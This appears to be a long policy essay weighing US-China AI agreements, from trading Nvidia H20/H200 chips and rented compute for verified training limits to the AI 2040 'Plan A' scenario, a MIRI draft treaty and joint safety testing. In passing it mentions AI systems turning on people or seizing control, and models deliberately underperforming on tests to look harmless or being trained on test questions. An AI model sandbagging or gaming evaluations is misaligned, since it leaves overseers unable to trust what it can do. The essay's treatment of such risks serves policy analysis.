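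Their rule is safer for the United States but gives China only a weak incentive, because it offers chips that China can nearly make for itself. Rhodium Group points out that any such sliding scale would also give Beijing another reason to support Huawei, since each Chinese advance would force Washington to relax its controls further.

A chip like Nvidia's H20 might suit a bargain better. Nvidia designed it in 2023 to comply with American rules, with much less computing power but plenty of memory, so it runs large models well but is bad at training them. China could use H20s to serve customers, but they would not help much with a training run above the agreed cap. The distinction between training and running a model is less clear than it used to be, because developers now do part of their training by having a model produce and check many answers, which is much like running it. Rhodium Group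 also notes that running AI throughout Chinese industry is a strategic goal for Beijing, so some Americans would object even to the H20.

### Rented computing

Washington could also let Chinese companies rent time on American chips in other countries. Many already rent it through data centres in places such as Malaysia. The operator keeps the chips and can cut off a customer within hours, which makes this the easiest benefit to withdraw.

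Verifying how rented computing is used would require little access to Chinese territory. The operator could record what each customer ran, and inspectors could check the records in a third country. But the inspectors would learn nothing about data centres inside China, where a covert project would more likely be. The agreement would still need inspections there, and China would get rented computing in return for accepting them.

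China's main worry would be depending on a service that Washington can switch off. Rhodium Group describes it as a core principle in Beijing never to leave the country's economy or security at the mercy of its main rival. Chinese companies would also have to send valuable code and data abroad. Washington tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026, which moves it away from this design for now but also gives it a new restriction that it could offer to lift.

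The AI 2040 scenario takes the idea much further, placing Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia so that each side could destroy the other's if the agreement collapsed. Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia might not agree to this. In a crisis, each side might also rush to seize or destroy the data centres before the other did. Ordinary rental contracts would carry less of that risk, because a landlord can lock out a tenant without destroying anything.

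### Chips with location or usage checks

Under the last design, the United States would let China buy more or better chips if someone could check where they were, and perhaps how they were being used. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to verify, through built-in tracking or visits by auditors, that each exported chip stayed at its authorised destination. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that location checks would let the United States export more chips with less smuggling. Its proposal concerns exports in general and does not mention a deal with China over AI limits.

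Knowing where chips are would help Washington stop them from changing hands inside China, which Phillips-Robins warns would otherwise be difficult. It would not show whether a chip that had stayed in place was being used to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would need usage records for that, like those in Scher and Thiergart's scheme. Neither kind of check would cover Chinese-made or smuggled chips.

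Existing American checks on buyers would not help much either. According to Fudan University, the rules for customers outside China cover their business history before October 2022, the source of their money and their ultimate owners. Those checks help to catch hidden Chinese buyers, but if the buyer is openly Chinese, Washington has to ask what the chips are for.

Beijing has already reacted badly to a mild version of this idea. In 2025, Michael Kratsios suggested that Nvidia chips could contain location tracking, and Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 was a security risk (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). Nvidia responded that its chips do not and should not have "kill switches and back doors". Visits by auditors would not require hidden hardware, but they would revive the objection to foreign inspectors on Chinese soil.

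### The H20 and H200 sales

The United States blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then reversed itself in July during trade talks. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their China revenue from the H20 and a similar AMD chip. Officials gave conflicting accounts of what China had offered in return, neither of which involved AI safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had exchanged the H20 for rare earth magnets, Rhodium Group noted, but Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange.

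Little came of the arrangement. Nvidia reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter that ended in July, and said the government had not yet published a regulation to collect its 15 percent, according to Fortune (2025). The licences had only just started, so it was too early to expect much revenue. But China then told its companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*.

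Trump responded on 8 December 2025 by announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. FDD, a Washington research institute that opposed the sale, called it a harmful precedent for future negotiations. Phillips-Robins could find nothing that China had given in exchange. Trump had obtained a trade truce from Xi in October without offering chips, so he seems to have made the concession six weeks after he could have used it in negotiations.

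The licences carried conditions. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would review each application separately. Sellers had to send the chips for the American testing that worried the Fudan analysts, and show that the exports would not leave American customers short of chips and that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures. These conditions applied to companies and did not require the Chinese government to limit AI or admit inspectors. A House committee still voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such sales, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

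Deliveries were slow. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that an American export official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. Department records released by a House committee in November listed the 879,000 chips as approved but not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July another official, Jeffrey Kessler, described exports so far as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

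By then the main obstacle was in Beijing. In July Chinese officials were preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). They approved imports case by case, and by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story based on Financial Times reporting, says the US had allowed each company to buy up to 100,000. The Commerce Department's records from May list only 75,000 Nvidia chips for each, so Washington may have approved more later.

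To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing wanted the companies to keep the remaining chips outside the mainland. It let them ship chips to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

The 20,000 chips known to have arrived by August were just over 2 percent of those that Washington had approved by May. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), H200s for Chinese customers brought in less than 1 percent of the company's $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter, or under $890 million. In November Nvidia again forecast no such revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). EconoTimes relays a report that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, but the claim had already passed through two other news organisations.

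### What the sales suggest about a conditional trade

These sales weaken the case for offering H200s in return for verified limits. Beijing turned most of the chips away even though it did not have to accept inspectors, so it is unlikely to open its data centres to get more. The sales also show that an American licence does not guarantee delivery. An agreement would have to specify deliveries, and would need the Chinese government to let the chips in.

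But the sales do not show that China would refuse every chip deal. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April, so there was demand, but the government restricted purchases. It may have done so because it expected Washington to reverse its policy again, as it had on the H20. A formal agreement might make the supply more reliable and so more attractive, or it might deepen the dependence that Beijing wants to avoid. Chinese officials may also have been bargaining for newer chips by appearing not to need H200s.

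No one tested the most important question either, which is how much inspection access China would give for chips it really wanted. A test would require Washington to offer something better than the H200, such as Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, in return for a particular inspection. Beijing's restrictions suggest one promising variation, which is to offer rented computing outside the mainland. Beijing preferred its companies to use foreign chips there, and it is also where Washington could most easily monitor their use and cut it off. Beijing may therefore object less to rented computing than its stated views on self-reliance imply.

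### Whether delivered chips can be recalled

The United States cannot take back chips already delivered to China, even if it cancels the export licence, and those chips remain useful for years. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips from before the 2023 export rules, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. China could therefore keep to an agreement until it had enough chips, then break it.

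With a quota, Washington could reduce the loss by delivering the chips in instalments. Suppose it sent 50,000 chips every three months, each time after a satisfactory inspection. If China started a covert project and inspectors found it six months later, China would have received about 100,000 chips it should not have. If they took two years, it would have received about 400,000. The loss depends on the rate of delivery and the time it takes to catch a violation, so weaker inspections call for smaller instalments. Chips delivered before the violation are a smaller worry because China was complying when it received them, although it could now use them to cheat.

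Trump announced large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, but the Commerce Department took six months to approve the first 35,000 chips, reportedly in part because Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to make their promised investments first. Phillips-Robins suggested handling H200 sales to China the same way, releasing each batch when Beijing made progress on other American goals.

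But if China bought only a few hundred thousand H200s, Phillips-Robins expects that many would replace chips its companies would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad. An instalment small enough to reassure Washington might therefore add so little to China's computing power that Beijing would not accept inspections in return. I suspect this is the hardest problem for any version of the trade that involves shipping chips to China.

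Older chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a country that Washington cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind. This disadvantage would matter less if the agreement caps training runs, because the cap would hold back the best new models and old chips would remain good enough to help train a model that exceeds the cap. Old chips would also become more useful for cheating as developers learn to get more from the same compute.

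Rented computing offers the best answer, because the operator keeps the chips and can end a customer's access. But cutting off a customer would come too late if it had already trained a forbidden model and copied the weights home, so the operator would have to check jobs while they were running.

Washington could use location checks to learn that chips had disappeared, but not to get them back. If chips instead needed regular permission to keep working, withholding it would amount to a recall. That mechanism would also be a kill switch, which Nvidia publicly rejected at a time when Chinese regulators were looking for them. China might accept one on a few chips in a jointly monitored data centre, but it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting one on the chips its economy depends on.

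Easing controls on chipmaking equipment would be even harder to reverse, because a factory can keep producing chips for years after buying the machines. The machines need servicing, however, so Washington would retain some influence. Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to keep these controls even as it relaxed those on finished chips. Keeping them would deny China a concession that it requested in the 2025 trade talks and may now want more than H200s.

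China would face a similar problem. Once American inspectors had counted the chips in a Chinese data centre, Beijing could not take that information back, whereas Washington could immediately cancel the remaining deliveries. Beijing would therefore want to release information in stages too, perhaps opening a few commercial sites for the first shipment and more sensitive ones only after later shipments had arrived.

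## Mutual monitoring of data centres on equal terms

Some proposals offer China equal terms rather than chips. China would open its data centres to American inspectors in return for the United States opening its own to Chinese inspectors, and both countries would be subject to the same limits. But the United States starts with roughly ten times as much AI compute as China, so only the United States would give up a lead by accepting equal terms.

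### The steps of Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040* (2026), released in July by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make an agreement called Plan A, which delays until 2040 the superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

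In the Plan A scenario, American leaders make only good choices, while Chinese leaders are meant to behave as they really would, including by thwarting the United States when it suits them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also wrote parts of the scenario. China therefore needs a reason to agree. The reason given is that Beijing would share some of Washington's fears about AI and would also be losing the race, which would make an enforced tie attractive.

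The agreement would begin with new chips. The two governments would order the few firms that design and make advanced chips to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. This would give American officials a direct view of Huawei's production, which outsiders can now only estimate, and Chinese officials a say in where Nvidia's chips go.

The governments then track down the chips already in use. Most sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. By the proposal's estimate, the governments would find 98.5 percent of them. Owners move these chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can confirm that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

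The monitoring would be cheap if it worked. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology should take one or two years to develop. Friedman is less hopeful, because the project's assessment lists as not started or not on track core work on physical inspection and on preventing the monitors from leaking secrets. The scenario still goes from early prototypes to a near-complete count of the world's AI compute in about three years.

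The inspections would also be very intrusive. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that devices tapping the cables in a data centre could let a government read what customers type into an AI model. Plan A would exempt some computing from having its data stored, but the full exemption would cover only the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. The critique is mainly about governments spying on their own citizens, but companies and armies would presumably worry at least as much about a rival's auditors working near the same cables.

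### Published research and a shared ceiling

AI companies would have to publish almost everything about how they develop models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a rule under which everyone could see anything a company's researchers can see, such as training code or model designs, and outsiders could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

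That essay was written by an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who had just spent months negotiating with companies over what METR could publish about their safety. Under Plan A, a Chinese regulator who suspected an American laboratory of using a banned training method could check directly. Inspectors would still see trade secrets when they re-ran a training job, but this would matter less because the company would already have disclosed most of them.

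The two countries also agree to cap the capabilities of AI models. Existing companies keep training and selling models, and each government regulates its own companies. The governments raise the cap together in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at about the level of the best human experts. In the remaining years, they use models at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

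It is less clear how the governments would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators are content, but American regulators want to ban the method because tests before release would no longer show what a model could do. The American president calls Xi, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. More generally, practices are banned when most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider them unsafe.

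*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by raw power. It also doubts that the lack of a tie-breaking procedure is accidental, because any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. That may be true, but it is a weak answer for a government deciding whether to sign, which would have to accept the inspections at once without knowing what rules they would eventually enforce.

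Equality in AI would also require some equality in economic growth. Astral Codex Ten imagines the American economy growing by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. Plan A therefore confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor, so an agreement that starts with data centres would eventually cover factories too.

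### Who gains from the new shares of compute

Plan A would redistribute the world's compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group that sympathises with the plan, gives these shares:

| | Before the agreement | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% |

The American lead over China would shrink from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1 by 2040. The starting ratio is realistic, since it falls within the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated for chips installed by April 2026. The 2040 shares come from a story, and the description of the inspections doesn't explain why governments would agree on them.

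The United States would give up 45 percentage points, of which 12 would go to China and 33 to other countries. Those other countries would accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models, and a share of the wealth. If most of them were American allies, Washington might mind the loss less.

Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, so even with a 35 percent share, the United States would have thousands of times the compute it started with. But governments that fear each other care about how much compute they have relative to their rivals, and that balance would shift sharply in China's favour.

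China would also get American research methods without having to steal or rediscover them. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that one of the plan's four principles is to let other companies and countries catch up. He sees this mainly as a protection for the United States, rather than a concession to Beijing. He worries that a few chief executives, or one president, could use superintelligence to take over the country, and he thinks having several competing producers would guard against that.

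In return, the United States would get time to make AI safe and a detailed view of what Chinese laboratories were doing. How much that is worth depends on how dangerous Washington thinks the race is. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people, and a risk that high would justify accepting a smaller lead. An official who thinks the systems will probably stay under control would think the United States was giving away its best strategic asset.

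### A treaty that would halt progress

Plan A lets AI keep improving under supervision, whereas *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping that improvement, possibly for decades. The paper, written by staff at MIRI, an institute that wants an international halt, contains a full draft treaty with the United States and China as its first two leading members.

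The treaty would measure training in FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform, and ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much compute to train as the main cap allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

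Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of the permitted size would be a poor way to break the main cap. Governments would have 120 days to list and gather their chips, and would update the list every 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but think the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips, a number still well above their threshold.

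The treaty would also ban some research that Plan A would make public. Governments would stop work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could stay within the 10²⁴ cap and reach a level of ability that would take more than 200 times that much compute today.

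Enforcing the research ban might be harder for Beijing to accept than counting chips. American officials could interview Chinese AI researchers, though Chinese officials might sit in. Both countries would place auditors in high-risk organisations. China would also have to protect citizens who reported its violations, and other members, including the United States, would offer them asylum. Both countries would have the same duties, but the Chinese government would probably find them much more threatening than the American government would.

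On paper, the two governments would have equal power. They would sit on a council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. This fills the gap in Plan A, because existing limits stay in force unless both governments agree to change them. But a surprise inspection of a suspicious site also needs the council's approval, so as drafted, either government could block an inspection on its own territory. Each country's spy agencies would continue to watch the other, using information from the technical staff, but the veto removes one of the main advantages of having inspectors.

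### What the treaty offers its members

The main incentive to join is permission to keep using AI chips. Members can own, make and trade them under supervision, while non-members lose access. Members would normally get approval to buy chips from one another, so China could once again buy American chips that the export controls now deny it. This access comes with membership and is not a separate concession for admitting inspectors. Sales of chipmaking equipment, which China may want most, would need the council's consent, giving Washington a veto over them.

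Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead". It would more clearly give up the future lead than the present one, because American companies could keep running the models they had already trained, while Chinese companies could not legally train larger ones to catch up. The treaty would end China's fear that the United States might reach superintelligence first, but it would leave China less room to close the gap than Plan A would. For that reason, Beijing might reasonably prefer Plan A and Washington might prefer the treaty.

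Both proposals also need the cooperation of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan lets international inspectors check its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement could cover chips. Friedman thinks Plan A treats Taiwan and other suppliers as side issues even though they have their own interests and bargaining power. The criticism seems fair, especially because the plan gives Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, a role in auditing chip production.

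### Whether both capitals could accept equal terms

Friedman argues that Plan A mistakes a shared danger for a bargain that both sides would want. Friedman expects Washington to refuse to give China access to algorithms, time to catch up or a place near the frontier. If the plan instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as another way of containing China. Better inspections would not help, because the dispute is over which country ends up ahead.

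A simple calculation shows when a bargain could still exist. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100, a lasting tie at 60, and either losing or a catastrophe that ruins both countries at zero. Suppose also that the agreement produces a lasting tie and removes all risk of catastrophe. If Washington puts its chance of winning, barring catastrophe, at 80 percent, it should prefer the tie only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 25 percent. If it puts its chance of winning at 65 percent, that threshold falls to about 8 percent. A government that expected to lose would take the tie in either case.

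The agreement becomes easier for Washington to accept as its lead becomes less secure. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that Beijing might see no need for such an invasive agreement, since the American lead in AI models was about eight months and China was ahead in robots, batteries and electricity production. In the replies, one of Plan A's authors conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it was catching up, or if it did not think a gap of a few months could be fatal, but said that the United States would then have more reason to.

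This reply works only if the two governments roughly agree about who is winning. If each thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, neither would accept a tie unless it also feared a catastrophe. Public statements in 2026 suggest that both sides are confident, and American officials still describe their lead as a form of protection.

China might also value the tie at much less than 60. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders could understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. Published research and regular audits would also weaken the Communist Party's control over Chinese laboratories. American leaders do not own the laboratories or data centres, so they would need companies, courts and Congress to cooperate.

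Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies who coordinated constantly while still spying on each other. The example shows that distrust need not prevent cooperation. But those two countries were fighting a common enemy that had already attacked them both, whereas Washington and Beijing do not yet agree that they have one. Plan A's authors consider it a long shot. Friedman reports that they individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and the summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it.

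### China's position if the agreement failed

Forethought warns that if both governments signed an agreement and it later collapsed, China would have a far better chance of winning the resumed race than it has now, because it would have more than half as much compute as the United States and would know the same algorithms. Forethought fears that China could then use its industrial strength to pull ahead, and that the result might be a single global dictator.

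According to Friedman, the project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

The proposal would make the gains reversible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the agreement breaks down, the countries should return to roughly the balance they had before it. Each country would keep some chips in storage, in proportion to the original 80, 8 and 12 percent shares, and the two sides would destroy the newer data centres if the agreement failed. China would then be back at a 10 to 1 disadvantage. Forethought doubts that leaders would destroy the data centres. Even if they did, Chinese engineers would still know everything that American companies had published, and China would probably have caught up in chip technology.

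How much this matters depends partly on how long the American lead would last without an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the lead in algorithms is that short, publishing the algorithms would give China what it would soon have had anyway. China has found the compute lead harder to close, so the change in compute shares is probably the larger American sacrifice, though stored chips could partly reverse it.

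Forethought itself calls the objection "far from decisive" because it thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI systems seizing control by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance. That seems right for anyone who takes the first risk as seriously as Forethought does, but someone who thinks that risk is small would find the objection much stronger.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a blunter version of the argument: China could sign the agreement, keep a covert project going, and come out ahead even if the project failed, because the United States would have slowed down. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project in its scenario less than a 10 percent chance of winning the race, but the reader's point does not depend on its winning. A better reply is that if Chinese progress largely follows American progress, as Kokotajlo believes, slowing the United States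 would slow China too. This reply is weaker under Plan A, because China would see all the American research that continued.

### Other versions of the bargain

Forethought would prefer a version that keeps more of the present balance. Plan A restrains algorithms and lets compute grow, whereas Forethought would at first stop new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. This would avoid building up compute that could make a later race much faster. *Additional research for Plan A*, by members of the scenario's team, describes a similar version as more enforceable than Plan A itself. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, suggested that heavy limits on compute could by themselves provide an extra 15 to 30 years.

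But if nobody can build more data centres, the United States keeps its 10 to 1 lead. Washington would like that, but Beijing would have the same reason to refuse it as any other freeze. A deal could let China build up to an agreed share, but that would restart the argument over Chinese gains. I don't see a version that both governments would accept, because any deal either shifts compute toward China or doesn't, and one of them will object.

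Another way to protect the American lead is to publish less. Planned Obsolescence concedes that full transparency would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and "a huge chunk" of the US lead over China, and expects a more limited system in which independent auditors see the research and report on it. This would reveal less American research, but it would also give China less reason to join. Both governments would also have to accept the same auditors, and METR's troubles with American companies suggest that auditors struggle to get access even within one country.

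A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed keeping dangerous research secret from everyone except the two governments, with Chinese officials and researchers always present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. This would stop new methods from spreading to the rest of the world. Another commenter objected that if the laboratories discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little compute, both governments would know it, and either could use it in secret.

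The two countries could also build advanced AI in a joint project, often compared to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Inspectors would have one main site to watch, and companies would not need to publish their methods. But the partners would have to agree on a site, and the host country could seize it in a crisis. Each country would also be tempted to use the project's discoveries in a covert project of its own. The United States would have to share much of its lead from the first day, so Friedman's objection applies even more strongly to a joint project.

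Kokotajlo now favours a less symmetrical start, with the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. The United States could act without waiting for China and would show that it was willing to accept limits itself. But it would have less left to offer if China declined.

Scher and colleagues present a slower route to their treaty as a possibility, not a recommendation. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Later, each country would confidentially tell the other the location and capacity of its data centres and give notice of very large training runs. They would test inspections and negotiate a cap only after that. China would still reveal its weakness in compute at the second stage, before receiving anything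 more valuable than the same information about the United States.

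## Joint testing and shared safety research, with chips left out

Some American specialists want the two governments to set aside chips and inspections for now and share what they know about making AI safe. The value of this exchange to a future agreement on AI limits depends on whether the knowledge would help negotiate or verify that agreement.

### The case for leaving chips out

On 13 May 2026, as Trump's visit to Beijing began, Singer argued that a grand bargain to calm the AI competition would be neither realistic nor desirable, and that the talks should cover only the most extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, but AI developers have few standard tests, and a model can change after release, when the developer updates it or users discover new abilities. Singer thought the talks had a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese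 researchers had begun to work on the same problem. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

Sheehan (2026), Singer's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his version "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other country does. Talks would help both sides build safer systems and show each what precautions the other was taking. Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing about the other country's safeguards to assume that it has abandoned them to win the race, which would give them a reason to abandon their own.

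Joint testing and shared research do not require trust. The Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but Sheehan thinks a technical discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. This is useful evidence of competence but, as he admits, weaker evidence of what a government will do, because officials can understand a danger and still decide to accept it.

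Sheehan opposes loosening chip export controls in exchange for safety work because he thinks China would do that work badly. Making AI safe is a hard problem that keeps changing, and he doesn't believe anyone will make progress on it as a "half-hearted concession" to another country. If Chinese officials want only looser export controls, he would walk away.

Sheehan's argument is convincing for safety research and testing, which depend heavily on effort that outsiders cannot see. If a laboratory tests its model only because Beijing promised Washington that it would, it can choose easy tests and stop looking for problems once the model passes. The argument is much less convincing for AI limits. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre whether or not the host cares about safety, and a government that resents a cap on training can still keep to it. Sheehan's reasoning therefore does not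 rule out trading chips for verified limits, a bargain he does not discuss.

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow Sheehan's framework and apply it more strictly. They would exclude any step that one government takes only because the other has agreed to take it too, and they do not want the talks to aim even for shared norms. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. In their account, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy. They would wait to discuss red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides had built some trust. Sheehan is more open to binding agreements, which he calls a "bonus", and concedes that the parallel approach may not be enough.

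They also differ over what the United States should want from China. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from Chinese regulators, who have spent four years building a system for registering and testing models. He would borrow from its technical machinery but not copy the system itself, which began as a way to control online information. MacCarthy and Schonander worry more about Washington misusing the talks. Almost all leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download them. Both would welcome joint work on making these models safer, but they think Beijing would see any pressure to stop releasing them as an attempt to hold China back.

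*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), which MacCarthy wrote alone and published on the same day as their article, goes considerably further. He wants auditors to test models from both countries before release for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. The United States could require companies that host foreign open models to offer only those that had passed. According to an analyst he cites, Chinese models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Chinese developers might therefore take the tests to keep their American customers. In effect, they would accept testing in exchange for market access rather than chips. MacCarthy sees an exchange of information, with no agreement expected, as the first step towards this arrangement.

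A less idealistic argument for safety talks is that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as former American officials told Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Beijing can reason the same way about American ones. Both delegations would then have reason to attend but also to say little.

### What each side would learn

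*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers of joint research. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a rival the chance to plant a hidden flaw. The paper concludes that rivals could most easily share research on verification and on common protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents, and that model testing and shared infrastructure would be harder. These ratings are expert judgements, not experimental results, but they are awkward for Singer, a co-author of the paper, whose own proposal starts with testing.

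Ideally, shared research would make the other country's technology safer without making it more powerful. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing how their weapons worked. Few AI safety techniques can be explained while revealing so little about the technology they protect.

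A government that shares its testing methods shows its rival how to find dangerous abilities before a model's release. But testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques they use can also make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress toward it.

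Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, so the example expresses a general attitude more than a rule officials could apply. Singer is more definite. Officials could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. If technical exchanges prove too risky, Sheehan would discuss only general approaches to testing, though the other side would also learn less from this.

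**Threat reports.** Each government would warn the other when something goes wrong with AI or when criminals find a new use for it. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries proposed such warnings for national security threats shortly before they agreed on their incident channel. If an American model found a way into software that banks in both countries use, a warning would let Chinese banks fix it, but it would also show Chinese hackers where to look and reveal to Chinese developers what the best American models can do. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could safely agree on what counts as an incident and who must be told about it. The rivals would then have to decide how much detail to include in each warning.

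**Results on agreed tests.** Each country could run the same test on its own models and exchange the scores. Intelligence agencies would value the scores as a measure of how far ahead or behind a rival was, but could not learn from them how to close the gap. The scores would also be easy to manipulate, because a country could include the test questions in a model's training data to raise its score, or have the model perform below its true ability to make it look harmless. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest joint work on audits whose results outsiders can verify. They also suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would limit leaks, but the two governments would learn little about the extreme risks that Singer wants them to discuss.

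**Supervised access to a model.** Letting foreign testers question a model directly would resolve many doubts about reported scores, but it is also the easiest of these exchanges to exploit. The testers could use the model's answers to train one of their own, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that they might tamper with the model or the testing equipment.

The United States is not ready to give Chinese organisations access to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mythos, announced in April 2026, found previously unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic gave 150 organisations in 15 countries access so that they could strengthen their defences. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo's view that such access is now "politically radioactive", and they would keep it off the agenda.

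### Joint tests so far

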